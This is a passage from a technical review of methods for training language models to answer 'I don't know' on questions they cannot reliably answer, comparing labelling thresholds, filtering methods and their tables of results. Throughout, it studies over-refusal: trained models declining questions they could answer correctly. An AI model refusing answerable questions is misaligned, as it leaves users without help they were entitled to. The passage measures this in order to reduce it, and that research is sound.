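Many partly known questions probably concern facts that the model has stored but can't reliably recall. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, popular facts were only a few percentage points more likely than rare ones to be stored, but often over 25 points more likely to be recalled. Thinking before answering helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. If a model can think before answering, its developer could therefore first try training it to think longer about partly known questions, and only then consider "I don't know"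 as the target.

Labels for partly known questions also go out of date during training. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on MaybeKnown questions only, then sorted all the questions again. For Qwen2, 31% of the WeaklyKnown questions moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, and for LLaMA3, 43% did. Only 3% and 8% of the Unknown questions moved up that far. Some HighlyKnown questions moved down (21% and 14%). Part of this movement is chance, because questions can change category when the same model answers them again, but Li and colleagues attribute much of it to training.

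So a question labeled "I don't know" before training may be one the model could answer by the end. To address this, Li and colleagues train in two stages. In the second, they train on the questions that are MaybeKnown after the first, along with some HighlyKnown ones to reduce forgetting.

Accuracy is also easiest to damage on partly known questions. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on a mix of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, compared with 13 points on HighlyKnown questions.

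A developer can also train on both answers and abstentions for the same question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes sampling four responses to each question with a prompt that allows the model to abstain. The developers keep fully correct answers and abstentions, and discard the rest. If the model gives two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the training set includes the two answers and the abstention. But this method relies on the model already abstaining on some samples. If it gives one right answer and three wrong ones, the training set includes only the right answer and no record of the three errors.

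### The case for dropping the middle

Sampling error can give two similar, partly known questions opposite targets. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou et al., 2026) argues that these contradictory targets make models abstain too often on some questions and too rarely on others, and proposes training only on clear cases.

An earlier paper, *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024), used two thresholds on the model's confidence in its answer. It counted questions above the upper threshold as known and those below the lower one as unknown, and dropped the ones in between.

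A simple way to drop partly known questions, which An and colleagues call R-Tuning-01, is to draw ten answers to each question and keep the question only if all ten are right or none are. Some partly known questions still pass because of sampling error. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, this rule would keep about 632, of which about 32 have a true accuracy of 0.2 or 0.8.

Their own method, GeoDe, selects questions with a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations:

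1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a second model grades the answers.
2. The developer records the activations at the last token of each question, before the model begins to answer, and trains the probe to predict from them whether the answer will be right. The predicted probability is σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the number b.
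3. The boundary lies where this probability is 0.5. For each of the remaining 77,600 or so training questions, the developer calculates the distance from the boundary, |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.
4. The developer keeps the quarter of the questions that lie farthest from the boundary, about 19,400.
5. Questions on the "right" side of the boundary get the reference answer as their target, and those on the "wrong" side get "I don't know".

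GeoDe needs far fewer answers than repeated sampling, because the model has to answer only the 10,000 questions used to train the probe.

An and colleagues measure success with a reliability score that compares the trained model with the original one. The score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for abstaining, and each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the earlier invented results for 100 questions, the trained model kept 48 of the 60 correct answers (80% recall). Those 48 were among 61 answers it gave, excluding the 4 questions it had learned to answer (79% precision), so the answering F1 is 79. It abstained on 25 of the 36 questions it still couldn't answer (69% recall), and 25 of its 35 abstentions were on such questions (71% precision), so the abstention F1 is 70. The reliability score is therefore about 75. A model that abstains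 at random half of the time would score about 50.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. "Nearest", "middle" and "farthest" refer to the distance from the probe's boundary.

| Training questions | Source of labels | Answering F1 | Abstention F1 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (R-Tuning) | One graded answer | 75.8 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| All right or all wrong | Ten graded answers | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
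| Unfiltered | Probe | 75.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | Probe | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Middle quarter | Probe | 74.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Nearest quarter | Probe | 75.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

Dropping the partly known questions raised R-Tuning's reliability by 1.2 points, and GeoDe raised it by 2.6. GeoDe's reliability fell to 75.6, below that of the ten-answer rule, when An and colleagues took the activations from the end of the model's answer instead of the end of the question. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, both versions of GeoDe beat R-Tuning by more than 2 points.

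The 4.4-point gap between the farthest and nearest quarters can't come from the amount of data, since each quarter contains the same number of questions. But it may have little to do with partial knowledge. Near the boundary, the probe was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would be right. Because the labels come from the probe, many of the nearest questions must have had the wrong target. A model might answer a question correctly every time and still be trained to say "I don't know" because the probe predicted a wrong answer. The comparison shows that wrong labels do harm, which would be true of any group of questions.

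An and colleagues also varied the share of questions they kept. The table shows reliability for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SciQ (science exam questions) and SimpleQA (very hard factual questions).

| Share kept | Approximate number | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 4,900 | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 9,700 | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
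| 25% | 19,400 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 38,800 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 58,200 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Keeping a quarter worked best on three of the four datasets. An and colleagues attribute this to smaller shares leaving too little data and larger ones bringing back noisy labels. The noise explanation doesn't fit the figures very well. If the noise is worst near the boundary, cutting the share from 75% to 50% should help more than cutting it from 50% to 25%, but on TriviaQA the first cut gained 0.2 points and the second gained 2.0.

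The sharp drop at 6.25% might be due to the choice of questions rather than a lack of data. The most extreme questions are probably the easiest to tell apart, so they may teach the model little about where to stop answering. Training on 4,900 questions drawn at random from the farthest quarter would show which explanation is right.

If partly known questions are dropped from the training data, the developer can't control how heavily a wrong answer counts against abstaining. No training target shows the model whether to answer a question that it would get right 30% or 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model will still answer some of these questions and abstain on others, but the developer hasn't chosen the accuracy above which it answers.

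### Do the findings conflict?

These findings mostly don't conflict, because they concern different skills. Gekhman and colleagues and Ye and colleagues compared training sets in which every target was an answer, and they scored models by how many questions they got right. An and colleagues mixed answers with abstentions and scored models on both. When they kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, the abstention F1 rose by 2.7 points and the answering F1 fell by 0.3. We would expect this if partly known questions help a model answer but make it harder to learn when to abstain, although a 0.3-point drop is weak evidence that they help with answering.

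GeoDe also raised the answering F1 by 1.9 points. The model didn't necessarily recall more facts, because this score also rises when a model stops answering questions it gets wrong.

The findings on which questions to drop also conflict less than the word "middle" suggests. WeaklyKnown questions were poor training material even for teaching a model to answer. A developer could drop them and keep the MaybeKnown questions without contradicting any of these results, but none of these experiments tested that combination in abstention training.

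Dropping all the partly known questions could make the model worse at recalling their answers, and the reliability score wouldn't show it. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown questions, accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones fell from about 16% to under 5%. The reliability score counts a question as unknown if the original model's greedy answer was wrong, as it nearly always is on WeaklyKnown questions. Abstaining on them therefore raises the score, whether or not the trained model could still sometimes recall the answer.

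Finally, filtering changes more than the share of partly known questions. It can reduce the size of the training set, and it can change the ratio of answers to abstentions, which An and colleagues found to affect behaviour by itself. An experiment to separate these explanations would hold that ratio fixed. The developer would draw enough samples to measure each question's accuracy well, set aside 2,000 partly known questions (half of them above 0.5 and half below), and train one model on each of these sets:

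| Training set | All right, target is the answer | All wrong, target is "I don't know" | Partly known, target is the answer | Partly known, target is "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes only | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer extremes | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle split at 0.5 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Middle split at random | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Middle answered | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
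| Middle relabelled | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Half of the targets in every set are abstentions. Each trained model would take the same test twice. In one run, the software would block "I don't know", so the model would have to answer every question and its accuracy would show what it can recall. In the other, the model could abstain, and the developer would compare the models' risk at the same coverage.

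If partly known questions help a model answer, "middle answered" should beat "extremes only" when the model cannot abstain. If they make it harder to learn when to abstain, "extremes only" should have lower risk than "middle split at 0.5". If the problem is instead wrong labels, the random split should do much worse than the split at 0.5. The split at 0.5 should then do about as well as the extremes. Any difference between the two sets of extremes would come only from the amount of data.

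## Why trained models refuse questions they can answer

The accuracy threshold a developer uses to label questions as known can differ from the one the trained model acts on. To measure the model's effective threshold, the developer can group test questions by the original model's sampled accuracy and check how often the trained model answers the questions in each group. The effective threshold is the accuracy at which it answers half of them. This can be much higher than the labelling threshold. For example, the smallest model that Cheng and colleagues trained refused 43% of the questions labelled known, although DPO recovered some correct answers.

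Part of the gap comes from how a model chooses its reply. The trained model isn't given the sampled accuracy of a new question, and fine-tuning only changes the probability that its reply begins with "I don't know". Suppose there are 100 training questions the model can't distinguish, of which 60 have answers as targets and 40 have "I don't know". The loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% on such questions. The other 60% is spread over different answers. If the most likely answer has a probability of 36%, greedy decoding picks "I don't know". The model then refuses every question of this kind, although most had answers as targets.

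### Similar questions with opposite labels

The 100 questions above are an example of static conflict, the term Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) use in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* for questions that have similar internal representations but opposite labels. They measured it by comparing the model's last-layer activations for each unknown question with those for every known question. The conflict rate is the share of unknown questions whose closest match has a cosine similarity above a cut-off such as 0.97, where 1 means the activations point in exactly the same direction. Prompts that share a template may have similar activations regardless of the question, so the rate's absolute value is hard to interpret. But the rate fell substantially when they selected questions by the model's certainty as well as by correctness.

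Trained models may refuse questions they can answer because a model that has learned a falsehood may show no internal sign of doubt, so its activations can look just like those for a question it gets right. Zhu, Ma and colleagues argue instead that a small change in the activations can make the probability of the correct answer jump, while the entropy of the answers changes smoothly. But both are smooth functions of the same activations, so this argument doesn't show that certainty is a better guide than accuracy for splitting the questions.

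When labels go out of date because the model improves during fine-tuning, they call it dynamic conflict. Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict before training:

1. The developer measures correctness and certainty for every question. For TriviaQA, the model gives ten answers at temperature 1. Correctness is the sampled accuracy, and certainty is the average similarity between the ten answers, which a separate model calculates. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, correctness is the probability of the right letter, and certainty is the negative entropy of the probabilities of the four letters.
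2. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on 1,000 questions that the original almost always gets right, then measures everything again. This is the rehearsal run. Its training questions contain almost nothing new to the model, so any changes show what fine-tuning does to the model's existing knowledge.
3. Questions at or above the correctness threshold are candidates for the known group. Questions below it are candidates for the unknown group, unless their correctness rose in the rehearsal run, in which case the developer discards them.
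4. The developer keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, in a ratio of one to four.
5. The unknown questions get "I don't know" as their target, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the whole set.

The paper describes the third step in two ways. In the algorithm, an unknown question is kept only if its correctness fell in the rehearsal run. This would exclude every question with a sampled accuracy of 0, because accuracy can't fall below 0. In a figure caption, only questions whose correctness rose are excluded, which is more sensible.

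Dynamic conflict seems to matter less for TriviaQA than for MMLU. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rehearsal run raised correctness on 69% of the MMLU questions where it started below 0.5, but on only 12% of such TriviaQA questions. Even the 69% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the probability of an answer letter nearly always changes at least slightly. Random changes would raise it on about half of the questions, and many that improved may still be below 0.5.

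### CRaFT avoids errors by refusing more

Zhu, Ma and colleagues compared CRaFT with an ordinary split by correctness, using the same number of training questions and the same one-to-four mix. The table shows right and wrong answers as percentages of all test questions. The last column gives the lowest penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the credit for a right one, at which CRaFT scores better than the ordinary split.

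| Model and test | Original, right / wrong | Ordinary split, right / wrong | CRaFT, right / wrong | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 0.9 |

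CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the ordinary split in all four cases, although the paper presents it as a remedy for over-refusal. Its advantage is that it reduced wrong answers by more than it reduced right ones.

The score that Zhu, Ma and colleagues use, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, makes this advantage look larger. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

right − wrong × (original right / original wrong)

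A model that abstains at random therefore scores zero, which is a good property. But the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the original model's accuracy. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, the penalty is 66.8/33.1, or about 2, and CRaFT raises the score from 20.4 to 34.0. If the penalty equaled the gain from a right answer, the score would rise from 42.3 to 43.7.

Both parts of the method helped on average. Discarding the questions that improved in rehearsal, without sorting by certainty, raised the score in all four cases, but by less than 2 points in three of them. Sorting by certainty alone raised the score in three cases and lowered it by 6 points for Llama3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. In that case, the model gave more right answers than with the ordinary split, but the number of wrong answers increased by more.

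*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests why CRaFT refuses so much. The team trained Llama3-8B-Instruct three times on MMLU, changing only how they chose the known questions.

| Known questions in training | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 |

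The last column consists mostly of refusals. Known questions with the lowest correctness are the most similar to unknown ones, so they should cause the most static conflict, yet the model trained on them refused least. Conflict can therefore make a model refuse more or less, depending on which label is more common among similar questions. If the developer keeps only the easiest known questions, every training question the model has doubts about has "I don't know" as its target, and the model learns to refuse whenever it has some doubt. CRaFT probably has the same effect because it favors known questions that the model is certain about.

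Training a model to abstain on unknown questions can also make it abstain on questions it knows. Each training example changes the model's weights in a direction determined by its gradient. For every unknown question, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much this change increased the model's likelihood of abstaining on other unknown questions and on known ones. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the examples that taught abstention best also tended to spread it most to known questions. Their training method, GRAIT, gives less weight to examples for which the two effects are close. On all four in-domain tests, it made fewer errors than the ordinary split but also gave fewer right answers. They conclude that training can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

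### The mix as a second threshold

An and colleagues varied the share of known questions in the training set while keeping its size fixed at 20,000 examples. As this share rose, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The changes were large on TriviaQA and SciQ, where the model knows many answers, and smaller on Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

The mix of known and unknown questions in the training set can act as a threshold, making the model stricter even when the threshold in the labels stays the same. Suppose that 60% of a developer's questions are known, but the training set contains one known question for every four unknown ones, as in CRaFT. Known questions are then included at a third of their natural rate and unknown ones at twice theirs. If 80 of a group of 100 similar questions are known, the group's ratio in the training set is about 27 known questions to 40 unknown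 ones, so most of its targets are "I don't know". For answers to remain the majority, at least 86% of the group would have to be known, compared with 50% under the natural mix.

The best mix of training examples depends on the task. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), a report on a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents, compares shares of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two points. A share of 22% gave the best trade-off between unsupported answers and refusals. Above 26%, the model began refusing many questions that the documents answered. CRaFT's share of abstentions was 80%.

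The training method also matters. CRaFT updated all the weights when training on TriviaQA, while GRAIT used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Both tested an ordinary split by correctness with 10,000 questions and the one-to-four mix. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 40% of the TriviaQA test questions after full training but only 12% after LoRA, and Llama3-8B-Instruct refused 41% and 15%. The learning rates also differed, so LoRA may not fully explain the difference, but a developer can't predict the refusal rate from the threshold and the mix alone.

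Earlier safety training can add to the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training models both to refuse harmful requests and to admit when they lack knowledge. When the safety training came first, the models gave substantially fewer correct answers to factual questions. Training them to admit ignorance first preserved most of the correct answers, and the models still learned both kinds of refusal.

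Models also learn to refuse faster than they learn to answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, its hallucination rate fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy hardly rose until later. If training stops early, the model may refuse questions it would have learned to answer.

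### Refusals depend on the instruction

The prompts in most of these experiments also allow the model to abstain. CRaFT's training and test prompts both told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Without any training, this instruction made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse 41% of TriviaQA questions, about as many as it refused after training on the ordinary split. Training did improve which questions the model refused, as the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 37% to 31%.

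Wang and colleagues tested whether a trained model still abstains without an instruction permitting it to. They included that instruction in half of the training prompts and removed it from every test prompt. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions, which it could get right only by refusing, dropped to zero. They recommend always including the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before a user's messages.

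Surprisingly, training on prompts without the instruction didn't help, possibly because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces. If the model never said "I don't know" without being told it could, it would never be rewarded for it. Supervised fine-tuning may avoid this problem because it provides the refusal as a target. The result also may not carry over to a split by sampled accuracy, because the questions were unanswerable for anyone, not just unknown to the model.

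Researchers can use the prompt to control how often a model refuses. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this by varying how strongly the instruction encourages refusal and how many of the sample answers in the prompt are refusals. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that, with the same questions and images, moving the instruction changed which questions some models refused, even when the change was not visible in the overall refusal rate.

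### Retrieved documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects refusals. They used SliCK's categories to find questions that Qwen-2.5-7B could answer without documents, then asked those questions with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, and with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentages of these questions that each version answered correctly and refused. The remaining questions were answered incorrectly.

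| Version | No documents, right / refused | Ten irrelevant, right / refused | One relevant, nine irrelevant, right / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 78 / 0 | 14 / 36 | 99 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 56 / 11 | 14 / 68 | 90 / 7 |
| Training with irrelevant documents | 71 / 4 | 57 / 27 | 80 / 17 |

With ten irrelevant documents, R-Tuning almost doubled the refusal rate, from 36% to 68%. Zhou and colleagues count these refusals as over-refusal because the model could answer the questions without documents. But the share of right answers stayed at 14%, so nearly all of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. The irrelevant documents were already preventing the model from giving right answers that it could give without them. R-Tuning did more harm without documents, where the share of right answers fell by 22 points. Only about half of that loss came from refusals, and the rest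 came from questions that the model now answered wrongly.

The last row comes from in-context fine-tuning, in which the training prompts contain documents. In this version, all the documents were irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model could answer the question and a refusal if it couldn't. The model learned to ignore irrelevant documents and got 57% of the questions right instead of 14%. However, it also refused more questions when one of the documents contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues trained another version with relevant documents and used an answer as the target for every question. That model stopped refusing altogether, even when it couldn't answer the question.

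Trained models still over-refuse when given documents that contain the answer. When An and colleagues tested their models with such documents, the original model answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% after R-Tuning and 52% after GeoDe's filtering by activations at the end of the question. In this test, GeoDe reduced correct answers about as much as it reduced errors.

Documents can also make refusals more accurate in models without special abstention training. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about the video game *Minecraft*, including questions about features too recent for the models or the documents to cover. With no documents, Gemma 4 31B responded that it lacked the answer to 6% of these unanswerable questions. With five retrieved passages, it did so for 83%, and it still attempted 96% of the answerable ones. The search had found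 the passage needed for 91% of the answerable questions, so passages without the answer were good evidence that a question was unanswerable. The same evidence was misleading in the test by Zhou and colleagues, because the model could already answer the questions without documents.

### New questions in a familiar format

Abstention transfers to some new sets of questions. An and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with R-Tuning and tested it on science exam questions from SciQ. Its abstention F1 was 58, compared with 6 for the original model with only an instruction to abstain, but its answering F1 fell from 83 to 70. The trained model also refused 98% of questions about invented things, compared with 78% for the original model with the instruction, though this could reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than an ability to tell which questions to refuse.

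On Natural Questions, the tendency to refuse seems to have transferred better than the judgement of when to refuse. In tests by An and colleagues, R-Tuning had the same reliability score as the instruction alone, 58.7, because it abstained better but answered worse. Zhu, Ma and colleagues found that after training on the ordinary split, Llama3-8B-Instruct refused 57% of Natural Questions, yet 60% of the answers it gave were wrong, the same share as before training. Some of those errors may come from fine-tuning itself, since training the model to answer everything raised the share to 70%. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which covers models trained on questions about facts that change over time, also reports some improvement on other kinds of questions but concludes that abstention is hard to transfer.

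The successful cases have the same format as the training data, with a short question, no documents and an instruction that permits the model to abstain. The model can then use the same internal signs that it lacks a fact, even if the subject is new. Removing the instruction or adding documents can make the model more or less likely to refuse every question, whether or not it knows the answer. A developer who expects several kinds of prompt should therefore include them all in the training set and label the questions separately for each, because the same question may need an answer as its target in one prompt and "I don't know" in another.

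## What graded labels add to a binary split

A binary label records only which side of the threshold a question's sampled accuracy falls on. At a threshold of 0.1, the model is trained to answer a question it gets right once in ten samples, just as it is trained to answer one it gets right every time. Graded labels keep this difference. They might help the model learn a better boundary between questions to answer and questions to decline. They might also help the user judge how far to trust each answer, or let the developer choose the threshold after training. A method can provide one of these benefits without the others.

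### One question labelled four ways

Yang and colleagues compared three graded methods with their binary one. If the model answers the question about Lee DuBridge's field ten times and says "Physics" seven times and "Music" three times, its sampled accuracy is 0.7.

| Method | Training target |
|---|---|
| Binary, threshold 0.1 | "Physics" |
| Numerical prefix | A statement of about 70% confidence, then "Physics" |
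| Verbal prefix | A phrase expressing fairly high confidence, then "Physics" |
| MULTISAMPLE | "Physics" in seven examples, an apology for not being able to answer in the other three |

The two prefix methods keep the threshold of 0.1. If none of the ten samples is correct, the target is an apology, as in the binary method. Otherwise, the target is a correct answer with the stated confidence in front.

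MULTISAMPLE has no explicit threshold. It turns each of a question's ten samples into a separate training example and replaces wrong answers with apologies, so 8,000 questions produce 80,000 examples. It differs most from the binary method on questions with low sampled accuracy. If only one of the ten samples is correct, the binary target is an answer, while nine of the ten MULTISAMPLE targets are apologies.

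Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-13B with each method and tested it on TriviaQA. The last two columns of the table convert their scores into counts per 100 questions, using the original model's 74 right and 26 wrong answers. The counts of avoided errors are upper limits, because the prudence score excludes questions that the model learned to answer.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
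|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, threshold 0.1 | 47.70 | 9.94 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Numerical prefix | 61.11 | 12.38 | 16.1 | 9.1 |
| Verbal prefix | 58.91 | 10.68 | 15.5 | 7.9 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 67.72 | 15.89 | 17.8 | 11.7 |

All three graded methods avoided more errors than the binary method but also lost more correct answers. Their honesty scores were 74.4, 74.1 and 75.9, compared with 68.9 for binary labels. MULTISAMPLE scored highest, but the honesty score weights an avoided error about 2.8 times as heavily as a lost correct answer. With equal weights, the verbal prefix does best. MULTISAMPLE is better than the verbal prefix only if an error does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

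### The threshold hidden in mixed labels

MULTISAMPLE differs from the binary method in more than the grade. Let p be a question's sampled accuracy and a the probability that the trained model abstains on it. The part of the training loss that depends on a is

−p · log(1 − a) − (1 − p) · log a

This is lowest when a = 1 − p. A model that fits its labels perfectly would therefore abstain on the DuBridge question 30% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, it gives the most likely reply. If its correct answers all begin the same way, it abstains when 1 − p is greater than p, which happens when the sampled accuracy is below 0.5.

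The implied threshold is higher if correct answers start with different tokens, as "Physics" and "He worked in physics" do. If correct answers are split evenly among n first tokens, the model abstains when 1 − p is greater than p/n, so the threshold is n/(n + 1), or 0.67 for two first tokens and 0.75 for three.

MULTISAMPLE therefore probably has an effective threshold of about 0.5 or higher, compared with 0.1 for the binary labels, and part of its gain may come from this stricter threshold. Yang and colleagues did not test this inference from the loss function, but the results fit it. Compared with the verbal prefix, MULTISAMPLE avoided about 2.3 more errors per 100 questions and lost about 3.8 more correct answers, so the original model's greedy answers were right on roughly 62% of the questions that account for the difference. We would expect a model with a threshold above 0.5 to abstain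 on such questions.

MULTISAMPLE also changed the share of abstentions among the training targets. In the binary method, that share was about a quarter. With MULTISAMPLE, it is one minus the average sampled accuracy, which probably made it close to half, since half of the training questions had wrong greedy answers. CRaFT showed that a larger share of abstentions can by itself make a model stricter.

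### Comparing the methods at the same strictness

The prefix methods test the effect of graded labels more cleanly because they assign apologies to exactly the same questions as the binary method. Compared with binary labels, the verbal prefix avoided about 3 more errors per 100 questions and lost only about 0.5 more correct answers. That is more than five errors avoided for each correct answer lost, whereas the binary model's abstentions avoided fewer than two. The extra abstentions were therefore much better chosen than the binary model's, and a stricter labelling threshold can't be the reason.

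The numerical prefix used the same threshold, and its extra abstentions avoided about two errors for each correct answer lost. The two prefix methods differ only in how they word the confidence, yet their prudence differs by 2 points and their over-conservativeness by almost as much, so differences of that size between methods shouldn't carry much weight.

To compare all three methods fairly, we need the binary method's prudence at the same over-conservativeness, which means following its curve as the threshold rises. The 13-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained at a threshold of 1.0 gives a rough estimate of the strict end of that curve. It answered 34% of questions correctly and 7% incorrectly. If training changed answers only by turning them into abstentions, the model lost about 40 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided 19 errors, which gives an over-conservativeness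 of about 54 and a prudence of about 73. MULTISAMPLE avoided nearly as many errors and lost fewer than a third as many correct answers.

A developer could reach any point on the straight line between the two binary models by choosing between them at random for each question.

| Method | Over-conservativeness | Prudence | Prudence on the binary line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical prefix | 12.4 | 61.1 | 49 |
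| Verbal prefix | 10.7 | 58.9 | 48 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 15.9 | 67.7 | 51 |

All three graded methods are well above the line, but the line is easy to beat. It represents a random choice between the binary models with the two extreme thresholds, and binary models with intermediate thresholds should do better. For example, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 relabels as unknown the questions on which nine samples out of ten are wrong, so it should prevent many errors for each correct answer lost. The two ends of the line also come from studies with different graders and training settings.

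MULTISAMPLE was not compared with a binary model trained on the same questions with a threshold of 0.5 and the same share of abstentions. If that model performed as well as MULTISAMPLE, the graded labels would have improved the boundary between known and unknown questions only by setting a better threshold.

### New questions

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on Non-AmbigQA, a set of questions from Natural Questions that each have a single clear answer. The original model got about half of them right.

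| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, threshold 0.1 | 30.98 | 9.80 |
| Numerical prefix | 47.30 | 12.22 |
| Verbal prefix | 51.11 | 13.62 |
| MULTISAMPLE | 64.73 | 24.37 |

MULTISAMPLE refused almost a quarter of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, up from 16% on TriviaQA. It still had the highest honesty score, 70.2, compared with 68.7 for the verbal prefix. Per 100 questions, it avoided about 7 more errors than the verbal prefix and lost about 5 more correct answers, so it is the better choice on this dataset even if errors and correct answers count equally. A strict threshold is better suited to datasets where the model is wrong more often.

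The verbal prefix is again the stronger evidence that grading helps. Compared with binary labels, it avoided about 10 more errors per 100 questions and lost about 2 more correct answers, almost the same ratio as on TriviaQA. The graded methods also declined far more of the questions about 2023 scientific papers than the binary method did. Because the two prefix methods use the same threshold as the binary method, their extra refusals here seem to come from the grade, or at least from having to state a confidence before answering.

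### Why a grade could improve the boundary

A model can't treat questions differently if it can't distinguish them, so it learns roughly the average label of similar questions. With binary labels, that average is the share of questions labeled known, whereas mixed labels make it the average accuracy. In the earlier example, the model couldn't distinguish 60 questions with an accuracy of 0.6 from 40 with an accuracy of 0. A binary split at 0.5 made it answer all 100, and it scored −28. Under MULTISAMPLE, 64% of the targets for these questions are apologies, so the model abstains on all of them and scores 0, the best it can do without distinguishing the questions.

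Thresholding discards the grade, rather than the use of only two labels. Suppose 100 similar questions each have a true accuracy of 0.3. If the developer samples one answer to each and labels the question by whether that answer is right, about 30 are labelled known, which matches the true accuracy. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.1, a question needs only one right answer to count as known, so about 97 are labelled known. MULTISAMPLE is close to repeating the one-answer version of R-Tuning-R ten times, which reduces the noise in the labels without changing their average.

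For the prefixes, a plausible explanation is that the model has to learn which known questions it nearly always gets wrong, and that this helps it recognise the unknown ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers some indirect support, though it did not train models on graded labels. In all four models tested, the confidence a model stated in words helped predict whether it would abstain, even after accounting for confidence calculated from its token probabilities. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4), and stated confidence predicted correctness less well. Training that makes stated confidence more accurate may therefore help a model whose abstentions depend on it.

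Labels can also describe individual answers instead of whole questions. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, had a model answer each question ten times and follow each answer with "sure" or "unsure". A second model grouped the answers by meaning. The first model received a reward for saying "sure" when at least five of the ten answers agreed with the one it gave, or "unsure" when fewer did, and another reward if the answer was correct. On the DuBridge question, the model would be rewarded for saying "sure" after "Physics" and "unsure" after "Music", whereas a label for the whole question would treat both answers alike.

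An and Xu trained on ParaRel and also tested on three other datasets. The table shows the reliability score used earlier for GeoDe. The middle row for each model shows results for reinforcement learning with a single uncertainty judgment for the whole question.

| Model and method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
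| Llama3-8B-Instruct, reward by question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, reward by answer | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reward by question | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
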